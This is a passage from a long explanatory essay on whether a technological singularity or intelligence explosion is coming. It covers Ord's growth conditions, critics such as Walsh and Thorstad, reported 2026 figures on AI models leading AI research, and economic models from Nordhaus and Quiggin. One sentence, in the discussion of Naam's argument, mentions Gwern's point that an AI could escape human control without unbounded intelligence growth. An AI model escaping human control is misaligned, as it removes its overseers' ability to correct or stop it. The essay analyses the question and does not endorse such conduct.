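- ability grows beyond every finite level as the rounds go on (the boundlessness condition).

Exceeding one requirement doesn't make up for failing the other. The gains don't have to grow. If the nth round adds only 1/n to ability, the total still eventually passes any given level, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no limit. These shrinking gains produce a singularity if the rounds get shorter fast enough, while even huge gains don't if every round takes the same time.

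Solomonoff's simple model passes both tests, because each round is one doubling and takes half as long as the last. Moravec had found in 1999 and 2003 that computers of the nth generation must be somewhat more than n times as fast as the first, which is almost the same boundary. But a series of AI models can never satisfy the Zeno condition if each takes at least a few days to train. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

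The theorem also means that a shrinking doubling time is not enough to show a singularity is coming, because it can result from each yearly model bringing a bigger percentage gain than the last. If some measure of AI grew 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued.

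### The phases of an explosion

Ord expects something close to the example with the three-month floor. At first, human researchers produce exponential progress. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new exponential at machine speed. Finally, ability levels off as it approaches some ceiling.

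The fast exponential might not last long. If the growing quantity were the energy efficiency of present-day transistors, which could improve perhaps 200-fold over an H100, growth at the three-month floor would reach that ceiling in under five years. Further growth would require a new kind of hardware, with its own factories and delays. Ord lists other possible ceilings, including the best neural network anyone could build and the lack of training data on subjects that people rarely write down. An explosion might therefore stop far below the limits of intelligence itself, and two explosions might stop at different levels.

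He adds that this does not imply the process would be safe or slow. If AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

Some quantities can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. One example is the average number of tasks an AI completes per mistake. For a system that is right 90 percent of the time, the average is 10. At 99 percent it is 100, at 99.9 percent it is 1,000, and at 100 percent it is infinite. Pocket calculators have been practically error-free on simple arithmetic for decades.

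In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) gives a similar example from chess, which has a perfect way to play. Suppose perfect play has intelligence 1 and programs approach it steadily, with intelligence t at time t. On this scale, intelligence rises at a constant rate to 1. But on the scale 1/(1 − t), the intelligence of the same programs has a singularity at t = 1.

Ord thinks one of the most popular measures of current AI behaves in the same way. The research organisation METR estimates the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task METR tests, but it might still learn slowly or have no original ideas.

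Whether growth counts as exponential also depends on the scale. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, because Elo is a logarithmic measure of those odds. A singularity would appear on either scale, since the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. It would disappear if the measure changed from mistakes avoided to percentage correct, which cannot exceed 100.

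### Speed, ability and the human level

A critic of the singularity can still expect machines to surpass people. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016), a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would then grow at a runaway pace. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but objects to the growth rates that are supposed to follow.

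Walsh first objects that speed is not intelligence. He adapts an example from Vinge: a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Hutter agrees and adds that the inhabitants of a simulated world would notice no change if the whole simulation, including them, ran faster. But Solomonoff's argument begins with machines that can already do research, and speed alone would make those machines much more productive. A thousand ordinary scientists who work ten times as fast produce ten years of results each year, as long as their experiments also run ten times as fast.

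He also sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point. People may be clever enough to build an AI that is not clever enough to start a runaway process, and to assume otherwise is to assume the conclusion. This objection is right about Good's argument, which stipulates a machine better than people at everything. It is weaker against the later models, which need only a machine that is good at AI research and could be better or worse than people at other things.

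Walsh considers his "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest. It holds that the ability to do a task is different from the ability to get better at it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that if people produce a human-level AI by machine learning, they can probably improve the learning algorithm soon afterwards and get a more intelligent AI. Walsh answers that progress in learning algorithms has been neither quick nor easy. A network that got better at recognising speech did not improve deep learning itself, and people find it much easier to learn a skill than to learn how to learn.

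This was a fair description of AI in 2016, when most systems did one narrow job. It fits current models less well, because developers now train them to write software and run experiments, the same work that produces better learning algorithms. The distinction would still matter if models turned out to be good at routine engineering but poor at coming up with the ideas that change a field.

### Diminishing returns

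Walsh and Thorstad expect each improvement to be harder than the last. In Walsh's example, each generation improves by half as much as the one before, so an AI can improve itself infinitely often and never get beyond twice its original intelligence. In Ord's terms, this system fails the boundlessness condition. But if the gains shrink more slowly, as ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, ability has no upper limit.

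Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. His examples include the falling number of new drugs per research dollar and the 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their inflation-adjusted spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

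For chips, however, the numbers are consistent with an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014 chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort grew 18-fold, so each doubling needed about 14 percent more effort than the last. If computers did all the research, and doubling chip density doubled their research effort, the effort available would grow by 100 percent with each doubling while the effort needed would grow by only 14 percent. Each doubling would then take 57 percent as long as the previous one, and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas would delay the singularity from Solomonoff's four years to 4.7.

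The calculation's weak point is its assumption that research needs only thought. A faster researcher waits just as long for a test wafer, so the time each round of research takes is a more serious obstacle to an explosion in hardware than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In other fields, such as drug research, difficulty has grown much faster relative to what each advance adds, so the same calculation would be less favorable to an explosion.

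Thorstad's other main argument is that the burden of proof falls on believers in the singularity. By his reading, they expect growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He writes that even doubling intelligence every two years for two decades would be a strong assumption. Because many quantities grow fast and then level off, as world population did, he thinks a few suggestive considerations are not enough to make such growth credible.

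This is a good objection to confident predictions of a gain of many orders of magnitude. The forecast of 540 million in ten years, for instance, depends entirely on a three-month floor that nobody has measured. Two papers defend weaker claims that don't require infinite growth, or even a gain of several orders of magnitude. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to the philosophical critics, defends a weaker version of the hypothesis, which it considers better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do within a short time.

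### Limits of intelligence and of computation

Intelligence may also have a ceiling. Hutter uses a mathematical definition of intelligence that scores every possible agent between zero and one by how well it achieves goals across all environments. This definition implies that there is a most intelligent agent, though no computer could ever run it. Hutter does not know where humans stand on the scale, but he suspects they are far from the top, since people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, with no sign that the series ends with people. Walsh makes the same concession. A ceiling would rule out infinite intelligence, but without knowing its height, we can say little about how intelligent machines could become.

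Walsh's last objection comes from computational complexity, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For some problems, even exponentially faster computers help little. If each extra city doubles the work of finding the shortest delivery route, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more cities in the same time. There are also problems that no ordinary computer can solve, however fast it is.

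The pseudonymous writer Gwern replies to this kind of argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Complexity theory usually describes exact solutions in the worst case, but in practice a good approximation will do. Researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Small advantages can also have large effects. Chess is just as complex for a program as for a person, yet the ratings of the best program of 2016 and of world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak imply that the program would score about 94 percent against him and win 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

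The writer Ramez Naam offers another version, which assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its designers could then design one only 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could do better by copying itself, and that Naam holds the amount of computation constant, while a capable AI could acquire more. He adds that neither Good nor Vinge required intelligence to grow forever, and that an AI could escape human control without such growth.

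Chalmers listed diminishing returns and limits to intelligence among the possible obstacles, along with disasters and deliberate prevention. According to Hutter, he and Chalmers both thought the most likely thing to stop a singularity was disinclination, meaning that people or the machines might choose not to go on, though they did not consider this very likely.

### How much of the loop is running in 2026

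AI has contributed to AI research for years. Ord mentions a 2016 system that found better methods of training neural networks and a 2022 system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a language model's computation. Each system carried out a single step in a process that people ran.

Anthropic claims that much more of the process is now automated. In September 2026 it reported that its AI model, Claude, "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures are weak evidence for the exact level because Anthropic reported them itself and used its own models to make the ratings. But a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months would be hard to explain by rating errors alone, unless the rating standards also changed.

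So far, this has not produced a comparable jump in the speed of progress. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration, though this too is the company's own assessment. The Epoch Capabilities Index, an outside measure, has also been rising, but a constant rise on that scale is consistent with either linear or exponential growth in the underlying ability.

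The two findings from Anthropic are compatible. Suppose the work Claude leads used to take 26 percent of the time needed to develop a new model and now takes none. The other 74 percent still takes as long as before, so the whole process is only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. This calculation is crude, because AI also helps with the work that people lead and researchers can use the time they save to try more ideas, but it shows why automation can go quite far before the pace changes much. The effect then grows quickly. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly, development would be ten times as fast. Steps that nobody can automate or hurry, such as a long training run, limit the speed-up.

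Past progress is not enough to determine whether the loop will end in an explosion. Ord points out that feedback can strengthen or weaken over time, so even a good measurement of r over a few years would be limited evidence. He recommends measuring the generation times directly, and suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report how long each round of training takes.

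## Whether cheaper computing speeds up the whole economy

Premise 5 also requires fast progress in computing to spread to everything else people pay for, such as housing, food and medical care. Economists doubt that this happens automatically. When the price of something collapses, people may spend a smaller share of their income on it, and growth in the whole economy then depends on whatever improves slowly. Tractors, fertiliser and better seeds, for example, made food much cheaper, but people can only eat so much, and farms now account for about 1 percent of American output. If farms doubled their productivity again, the economy would gain less than 1 percent.

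### Elasticity and a two-sector economy

The elasticity of substitution between two goods is the percentage by which the quantity people buy of one, relative to the other, rises when its relative price falls by 1 percent. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to everything else. If the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much computing relative to other things, and its share of their spending stays the same. If it is 1.25, they buy about 2.4 times as much, and spending on computing rises 19 percent relative to other spending. If it is 0.75, they buy about 1.7 times as much, and relative spending falls 16 percent.

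Now take an economy that produces only computing and "everything else". Productivity in computing grows at a logarithmic rate of 40 percent a year, which is ordinary growth of 49 percent, the rate that Epoch AI measured for AI chips. Productivity in everything else grows 1 percent a year. Computing starts at 5 percent of spending. Nordhaus shows that the ratio of spending on the two sectors changes at a logarithmic rate of

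(σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂),

where σ is the elasticity and h₁ and h₂ are the two rates of productivity growth. With σ = 1.25, this is 0.25 × 39, or 9.75 percent a year. The ratio starts at 5 to 95, so it has to rise 19-fold before computing makes up half of all spending, which takes 30 years. With σ = 0.75, the ratio shrinks at the same rate and halves about every seven years.

Growth in the whole economy is the average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending.

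| Year | Computing's share, σ = 1.25 | Total growth per year | Computing's share, σ = 0.75 | Total growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.0% | 5% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 12% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 27% | 11.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 50% | 20.3% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 87% | 35.1% | 0.04% | 1.0% |

Computers improve equally fast in both economies, so you could not tell from a price chart which one you were in. William Baumol described the stagnant case in the 1960s, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease.

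### Quiggin's knife-edge

The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a blog post prompted by Kurzweil's book, argued that the outcome depends on this elasticity. If future computers mostly do the same things as today's at almost no cost, their contribution to growth shrinks to nothing. If digital technology instead takes over more and more of what people produce, as it had already done with photography and music, each activity it takes over starts to improve as fast as computers do. Quiggin gave the example of communications, where by his figures technical progress rose from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990. He called the situation a knife-edge because growth continues at its usual 3 percent or so only if the elasticity is very close to one.

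He thought the elasticity was slightly above one, since information technology had taken a rising share of investment but still drove only a small part of the economy. He suggested it might stay near one because many problems may eventually become like weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponential growth in computation. He admitted that he had not worked this through, but the derivation is short. If every doubling of computation is worth the same sum to a buyer, then C units are worth a × ln C, where a is a constant. The buyer stops when one more unit is worth its price p, which happens when a/C = p. Spending, p × C, therefore equals a at any price, so the elasticity is exactly one.

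In October 2026, Quiggin reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) as an answer to the current debate about AI and growth. The following month, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) applied the argument to AI tokens. Tokens are getting much cheaper and demand for them is growing fast, but the companies building data centres also need their revenue to grow, which requires a price elasticity of demand above one. If superintelligent agents arrive, Quiggin expects AI to take over the economy. If AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other work alone, he expects society to benefit but most of the money invested in data centres to be lost. He found the second outcome slightly more plausible, linking to a chart of flat spending on tokens, but added that no one can tell for sure.

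The elasticity is hard to estimate from recent data. According to Epoch AI, buyers acquired about 40 times as much AI computing performance per quarter in late 2025 as in early 2023, while its price fell by a factor of 2.5. If they had responded only to the price, the elasticity would be about 4. But they also bought more because AI models had become more useful and because they expected future demand, so the true figure could be far lower. Flat spending on tokens while prices fall would suggest an elasticity of one or less, but that evidence covers only a short period.

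### When computers are an input to production

In the two-sector economy, growth can never exceed 40 percent a year, the rate of the faster sector. Nordhaus gets a more dramatic result by treating computers and software as capital that helps to produce everything, including more computers and software. He writes Y for output, K for capital, L for labour and A for a technology factor that makes each unit of capital more useful:

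- Y = F(AK, L), so output depends on effective capital and labour;
- dK/dt = sY − δK, so people save a fraction s of output and invest it, while a fraction δ of the capital wears out.

Suppose the productivity of capital, A, grows at a constant rate h. The effect on economic growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily firms can replace one with the other. If the elasticity is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck, capital's share of income falls toward zero, and output per person stops growing. If it is exactly one, growth is steady.

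If the elasticity is above one, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent and output becomes nearly proportional to AK. The growth rate of output is then h + sY/K − δ. Because A keeps rising, output per unit of capital (Y/K) rises exponentially, which raises the growth rate. Output grows only double exponentially, but Nordhaus calls this a singularity because the growth rate rises without limit. He dates the singularity to the year when growth passes 20 percent.

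With a fixed labour force, capital that becomes 10 percent more productive every year, and an elasticity of 1.25, Nordhaus's simulated economy takes about 70 years before growth becomes explosive. Workers end up with almost none of total income, but their wages are growing 200 percent a year by year 80, because output grows faster than their share of it shrinks. Workers whom machines can replace perfectly do much worse, since their wages fall along with the price of machines. Nordhaus compares them with the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once. Calculating machines eliminated the demand for this skill.

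### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus first tested the demand side, using up to 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which reduced growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six information-technology categories gained share as they got cheaper, but he found no consistent sign of elastic demand for them.

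He then ran six supply-side tests, also on American data. The second and sixth involve total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain.

| What a coming singularity predicts | Data | Result | 20 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | earlier studies; business data, 1948–2014 | ambiguous, near one | – |
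| Faster productivity growth | total factor productivity, 1890–2014 | negative; peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | – |
| Capital's share of income rising | national accounts, 1948–2015 | positive; up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | about 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | private capital since 1960 | negative; the ratio fell slowly | – |
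| Information capital a rising share of all capital | private assets, 1960–2012 trend | positive, but slow | more than 100 years away |
| Hidden gains from computers appearing as faster productivity growth in other industries | detailed industries, 1987–2014 | negative; no general acceleration | – |

His estimates for the first test are inconclusive. For 1948 to 2014, he gets an elasticity of 1.08 if technology favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 if it steadily favoured one of them. The figures for computers are also mixed. Over the whole period since 1929, most kinds of information capital gained share as they became cheaper. But between 2000 and 2015, computers' share of firms' capital fell even though firms were getting far more computing for their money, which implies an elasticity of only 0.6.

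Nordhaus circulated the paper in 2015, revised it in January 2017, and published it in 2021 in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the early version, the economist Robin Hanson reports that four of six predictions failed and that the best estimates put the elasticity between capital and labour below one. Futurism counted seven indicators in that version, including a faster fall in the price of capital goods, and said two of the seven were met. The 2017 revision has no separate test of capital-goods prices, and it makes a weaker claim about the elasticity, that it "cannot be reliably distinguished" from one. The published version has the same six indicators as the revision. Nordhaus concluded in all three versions that the singularity was not near.

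His two dates are probably too late even on his own model, because he gets them by extending past trends at a constant pace. In the two-sector economy with σ = 1.25, computing's share rises from 5 to 12 percent in the first ten years. Extended in a straight line, that rise would reach half in year 62, but in the model the share reaches half in year 30. But capital's share may be rising for reasons unrelated to computers. Nordhaus points out that some analysts attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement error.

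His case against mismeasurement also contains an arithmetic slip. Consumers' purchases of information technology are about 2.5 percent of GDP. He writes that if statisticians understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percent a year, they would understate growth in the whole economy by 0.025 percent. The correct figure is 0.25 percent, ten times as large. That is significant compared with productivity growth of 1 percent a year, but he considers the 10 percent an upper bound, and an extra quarter of a point would still be far short of an economic singularity.

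### The American economy in 2025 and 2026

Nordhaus's data end in 2015, before any large language model existed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates his approach every month. It tracks twelve indicators, including three of his. It leaves out the ratio of capital to output because each unit of capital would probably produce more in an economy driven by capital, so the ratio should eventually fall. This reasoning weakens one of Nordhaus's negative results.

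In July 2026 the lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation". It rated six indicators as neutral, including growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity. It found mild evidence in real interest rates, electricity generation, information equipment as a share of all equipment, and software as a share of software and research capital. It found strong evidence in capital's share of income and in the share of software and research in business assets.

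To rate an indicator, the lab compares its recent values with a simulated range centred on its 2010 level. A value at or above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th as strong. If the twelve indicators were independent and nothing had changed, two or three would reach the 80th percentile by chance, fewer than the six that did. But several of them overlap, and an indicator that was already rising before 2019 is rated higher if it keeps rising. Both indicators rated strong are long upward trends of this kind, which fit Nordhaus's slow route better than a recent jump caused by AI.

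Productivity has not jumped. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated, before the official figures came out, that American productivity grew about 1.9 percent in 2025, just under the long-run average of about 2 percent. It cites an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came from building computers rather than from what the rest of the economy does with them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* finds that between 2002 and 2024 American growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

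Investors may be expecting much larger gains. Investment in computer equipment has risen by 0.3 percentage points of GDP since mid-2023, according to *Prospects for Computer Equipment Investment*, a post on the blog Econbrowser. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate the productivity gains that would justify such spending. Capital spending by five large companies grew from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. In the model, a single AI boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. Depending on the scenario modeled, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030 and makes up 8 to 39 percent of the economy. Wachter and Wachter contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

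The high figures depend on the companies being right about their investments. If Quiggin's second outcome occurs, the spending will have been a mistake and will provide no evidence about growth.

### If machines replace labour itself

Economists estimate elasticities from data on past machines, which needed people to run them. Those estimates would be a poor guide to a machine that could do any job. Nordhaus points out that output per pilot doubles when a plane needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. Several writers have worked out how such a machine would affect growth, including the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones; Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy; and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in a 2023 review of the arguments.

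A country that doubles its machines today doesn't double its output, because it runs out of people to operate them. If machines also do the people's work, that limit disappears, and output can grow in proportion to the number of machines. The growth rate is then the share of output that people invest, multiplied by what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, minus the share of machines that wear out. Suppose people invest 20 percent of output and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. If a dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents a year, the economy grows 1.6 percent a year. To grow at Nordhaus's 20 percent, it would need machines that produce $1.25 a year per dollar. Full automation therefore lets cheaper and better machines raise the growth rate directly, but it doesn't make growth explosive by itself.

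Machines could also do research, so a larger stock of them would produce better technology as well as more goods. Doubling the machines could then more than double output, which is why growth keeps accelerating in these models. Davidson thought growth of 30 percent a year was plausible this century if AI can replace human workers. Erdil and Besiroglu also found explosive growth plausible, but thought the evidence did not justify high confidence.

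Aghion, Jones and Jones themselves give the main reply, which is that some tasks will resist automation. They argue that growth may depend on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve. In a simple case, every product needs many tasks in fixed proportions, machines do the automated ones for free, and workers move to the rest. If machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows about 2 percent a year. This could explain why growth stayed steady through a century of automation. In such an economy, cheaper computation adds nothing to growth unless it allows machines to take over another task.

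By the same arithmetic, the reply still allows output to grow 100-fold by the time people do only 1 percent of the original tasks. If machines never take over the last 1 percent, output stops growing there, so growth cannot accelerate forever. But if machines reached that point in twenty years, growth would average about 26 percent a year until then, which is above Nordhaus's threshold.

New kinds of work could keep the slow sector from shrinking that far. In a model by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, innovation keeps creating complex tasks that people do better than machines. Nordhaus answers that superintelligent machines would automate tasks faster than new ones appeared, though he calls this highly speculative. He also lists tasks that AI would have to take over, including laying hands on patients, reading bedtime stories to children and selecting presidential candidates. People may want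 a human to do some of these even if a machine could do them as well. In that case, better machines would not remove that part of the economy.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tests fairly directly whether labour is being replaced. It measures the share of each dollar spent on a product that pays for capital instead of labour, across the whole supply chain. At 100 percent, machines would make both the product and the machines used to produce it, without any human work. In electronics, the industry where Kurzweil's argument begins, this share is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

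## Why researchers do not agree about the singularity

In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun, in a lecture he reprinted in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (2026). A month earlier, Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues, including Clark, had concluded in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion. The two statements are consistent because the lecture and the paper define the event differently. Much of the public argument about the singularity also comes from differing definitions. The rest is a disagreement about facts, mostly about how far AI can speed up its own development.

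### What the word can mean

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, and many writers mix several of them. Kurzweil uses the term to mean accelerating change. In his 2005 book, as quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he defines it as a "future period" of very fast and deep change, so he does not mean a single moment.

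Vinge uses "singularity" to mean a point beyond which we can't predict events, because minds greater than ours will be making the decisions. The usual example is the chess computer Deep Blue. To predict its moves, you would have to play as well as it does. But even a weaker player could predict that it would win, so a singularity in this sense wouldn't make everything unpredictable.

In I. J. Good's sense, the singularity is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. In its strong form, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement led to an average of 0.9 others, one improvement would result in about ten in total, counting the first, and the process would die out, whereas at 1.1 it would not stop by itself.

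Hardly anyone argues that a technological singularity would involve a literal infinity. Sandberg found one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, who imagined infinite information at the end of a collapsing universe. Some critics have nevertheless dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because of the word "singularity".

The economist Robin Hanson treats a singularity as a jump in the rate of economic growth. He fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three exponential phases, which correspond to hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first phase, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. Each change of phase shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 140 to 250. Another change of that size would make output double every nine to sixteen days. On this definition two singularities have already happened,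 but two are very few to extrapolate from, and hunter-gatherer output has to be estimated because nobody measured it.

In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted most of these ideas into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He found that their modest claims support each other but their strong claims conflict. The modest claims are that technology feeds on itself, that minds smarter than ours would make the future very strange, and that such minds could improve themselves further. But if smooth curves let Kurzweil predict the technology of 2099, then superhuman minds will not have made the future unpredictable by then. They also will not have sped up progress much, because the old curves would no longer hold if they had.

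### Two futures and five verdicts

If AI took over enough AI research to double the speed of that research by 2030, and the speed then stayed at that level, ten years of work would produce what used to take twenty. Change would accelerate for a while, but Kurzweil estimates that the rate of major change doubles every decade, so a single doubling equals only ten years of his trend. Forecasters could adjust by halving the time they expect further progress to take. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less, and making a year's progress in a month requires a twelvefold speed-up.

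Even if AI improved at a constant rate, observers would see a sudden jump when it overtook people. Yudkowsky sketched this case, and Sandberg put it into equations. The range between an average person and a genius is narrow compared with the distance AI has already covered, so AI would cross it quickly.

| Sense of "singularity" | Research speed doubles, then levels off | AI improves steadily and overtakes people |
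|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | for a time | no |
| Prediction horizon | no, unless AI also overtakes people | yes |
| Intelligence explosion | no, the feedback dies out | no |
| Mathematical infinity | no | no |
| Break in economic growth | no | possible, if machines replace workers cheaply |

The answer changes again under looser definitions. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. By that definition, the first future is a singularity even though its speed-up stops at a factor of two.

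### Whether anyone can test the idea

Critics often complain that no evidence could refute the singularity. This is true of a singularity with no date, since a believer can always answer that it hasn't come yet. Some versions of Vinge's horizon have a similar problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares the present to falling into a black hole, where nothing seems to change as you cross the point of no return. If he is right, people inside the singularity may have no way to tell. Failed forecasts wouldn't show whether they were inside it either, because experts predict the distant future badly in ordinary times too.

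Other versions of the claim can be proven wrong. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came after 2030, and Kurzweil has a bet that ends in 2029. A break in the trend of economic growth would appear in national accounts. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* suggests a yes-or-no test for the intelligence explosion, which is whether an AI builds its successor without human direction (recursive self-improvement). In practice this is a matter of degree, since a company can automate a quarter of the work and then half. Chan and colleagues therefore want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms improve.

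Old data are little help in predicting an intelligence explosion, because they would not show a feedback loop that has only just begun. Researchers therefore rely on models, and they choose equations partly by which outcomes they find believable. Sandberg gives the example of a study by the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who let knowledge X grow at the rate gX^φ. They ruled out in advance both infinite knowledge at a finite date and knowledge that starts from zero at a finite date in the past. The first condition excludes every φ above 1 and the second every φ below 1, so their assumptions left only exponential growth (φ = 1).

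Sandberg answers, much like Solomonoff, that an equation can describe growth well for a long time and fail only near the point where it predicts an infinite value. He adds that people who expect a singularity are more likely to fit models that have one.

### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for long-run acceleration is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, with gaps that shrink from hundreds of millions of years to a few years.

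Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, gathered turning points from several sources and concluded that complexity follows an S-curve, with the present about halfway along it. Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of change doubles every decade. It is hard to tell from such data which conclusion is right, because the early part of an S-curve is almost exponential. When an S-curve has reached 5 percent of its final height, the matching exponential is only about 5 percent above it.

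Modis replied by criticizing Kurzweil's method and questioning whether the data were independent. Others objected to the choice of events. The biologist PZ Myers considered many of the early evolutionary events arbitrary choices, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suspected that people remember recent events in more detail.

Remembering recent events in more detail than older ones is enough to produce the straight line on Kurzweil's chart. Suppose a historian lists events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on. Each gap is half the age of the earlier event, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, and the gaps shrink toward zero as the list approaches the present. A historian in 1526 who listed events at the same intervals before that year would have drawn the same line, with the gaps shrinking toward zero in 1526. The writer Kevin Kelly objected in 2006 that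 the chart puts the singularity at whatever date it is drawn.

Kurzweil replies that he used fifteen lists made by other people and still got a straight line, which is a good answer to the charge that he picked events to fit. It doesn't answer Schmidhuber or Kelly, because all the lists come from people who know far more about recent centuries than about the distant past. Lists drawn up in 1800 or 1900 would be a better test. If the gaps between events on those lists also shrank towards the date of writing, the line would be mostly an effect of memory.

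Other milestone counts give very different dates. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins fitted an equation to five "mindsteps", his word for basic changes in human thought, and found they converge on 2053. A study of economic crises produced a date of about 2080. The physicist David LePoire put the midpoint of progress in physics at 1925, which would mean physics advanced fastest a century ago.

Hawkins's equation, as Sandberg prints it, put the next mindstep at the end of 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a supporter could say the prediction was nearly right, but the equation doesn't specify what counts as a mindstep. Modis's criticism of Kurzweil has a similar problem. He wrote in 2021 that, on Kurzweil's trend, the previous twenty years should have brought five new milestones as important as the transistor or the Internet, and that none had come. Someone who counts smartphones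 or gene editing would disagree, and no measurement could settle the question. Kurzweil's argument is stronger without the chart of milestones, since his price data are based on measurements.

### What the surveys asked

Few surveys of experts include a question about how likely a singularity is. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four surveys of AI researchers, from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. One question concerns the intelligence explosion directly. Respondents read an argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. They then rate how likely the argument is to be broadly right.

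In the first survey, sent to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, half of the respondents doubted the argument (24 percent answered "unlikely" and 26 percent "quite unlikely"), 29 percent leaned towards it (17 percent "likely" and 12 percent "quite likely"), and 21 percent answered "about even". The survey predates large language models. Its question also assumes that AI does nearly all the research, so it tests premise 5 but not premise 4.

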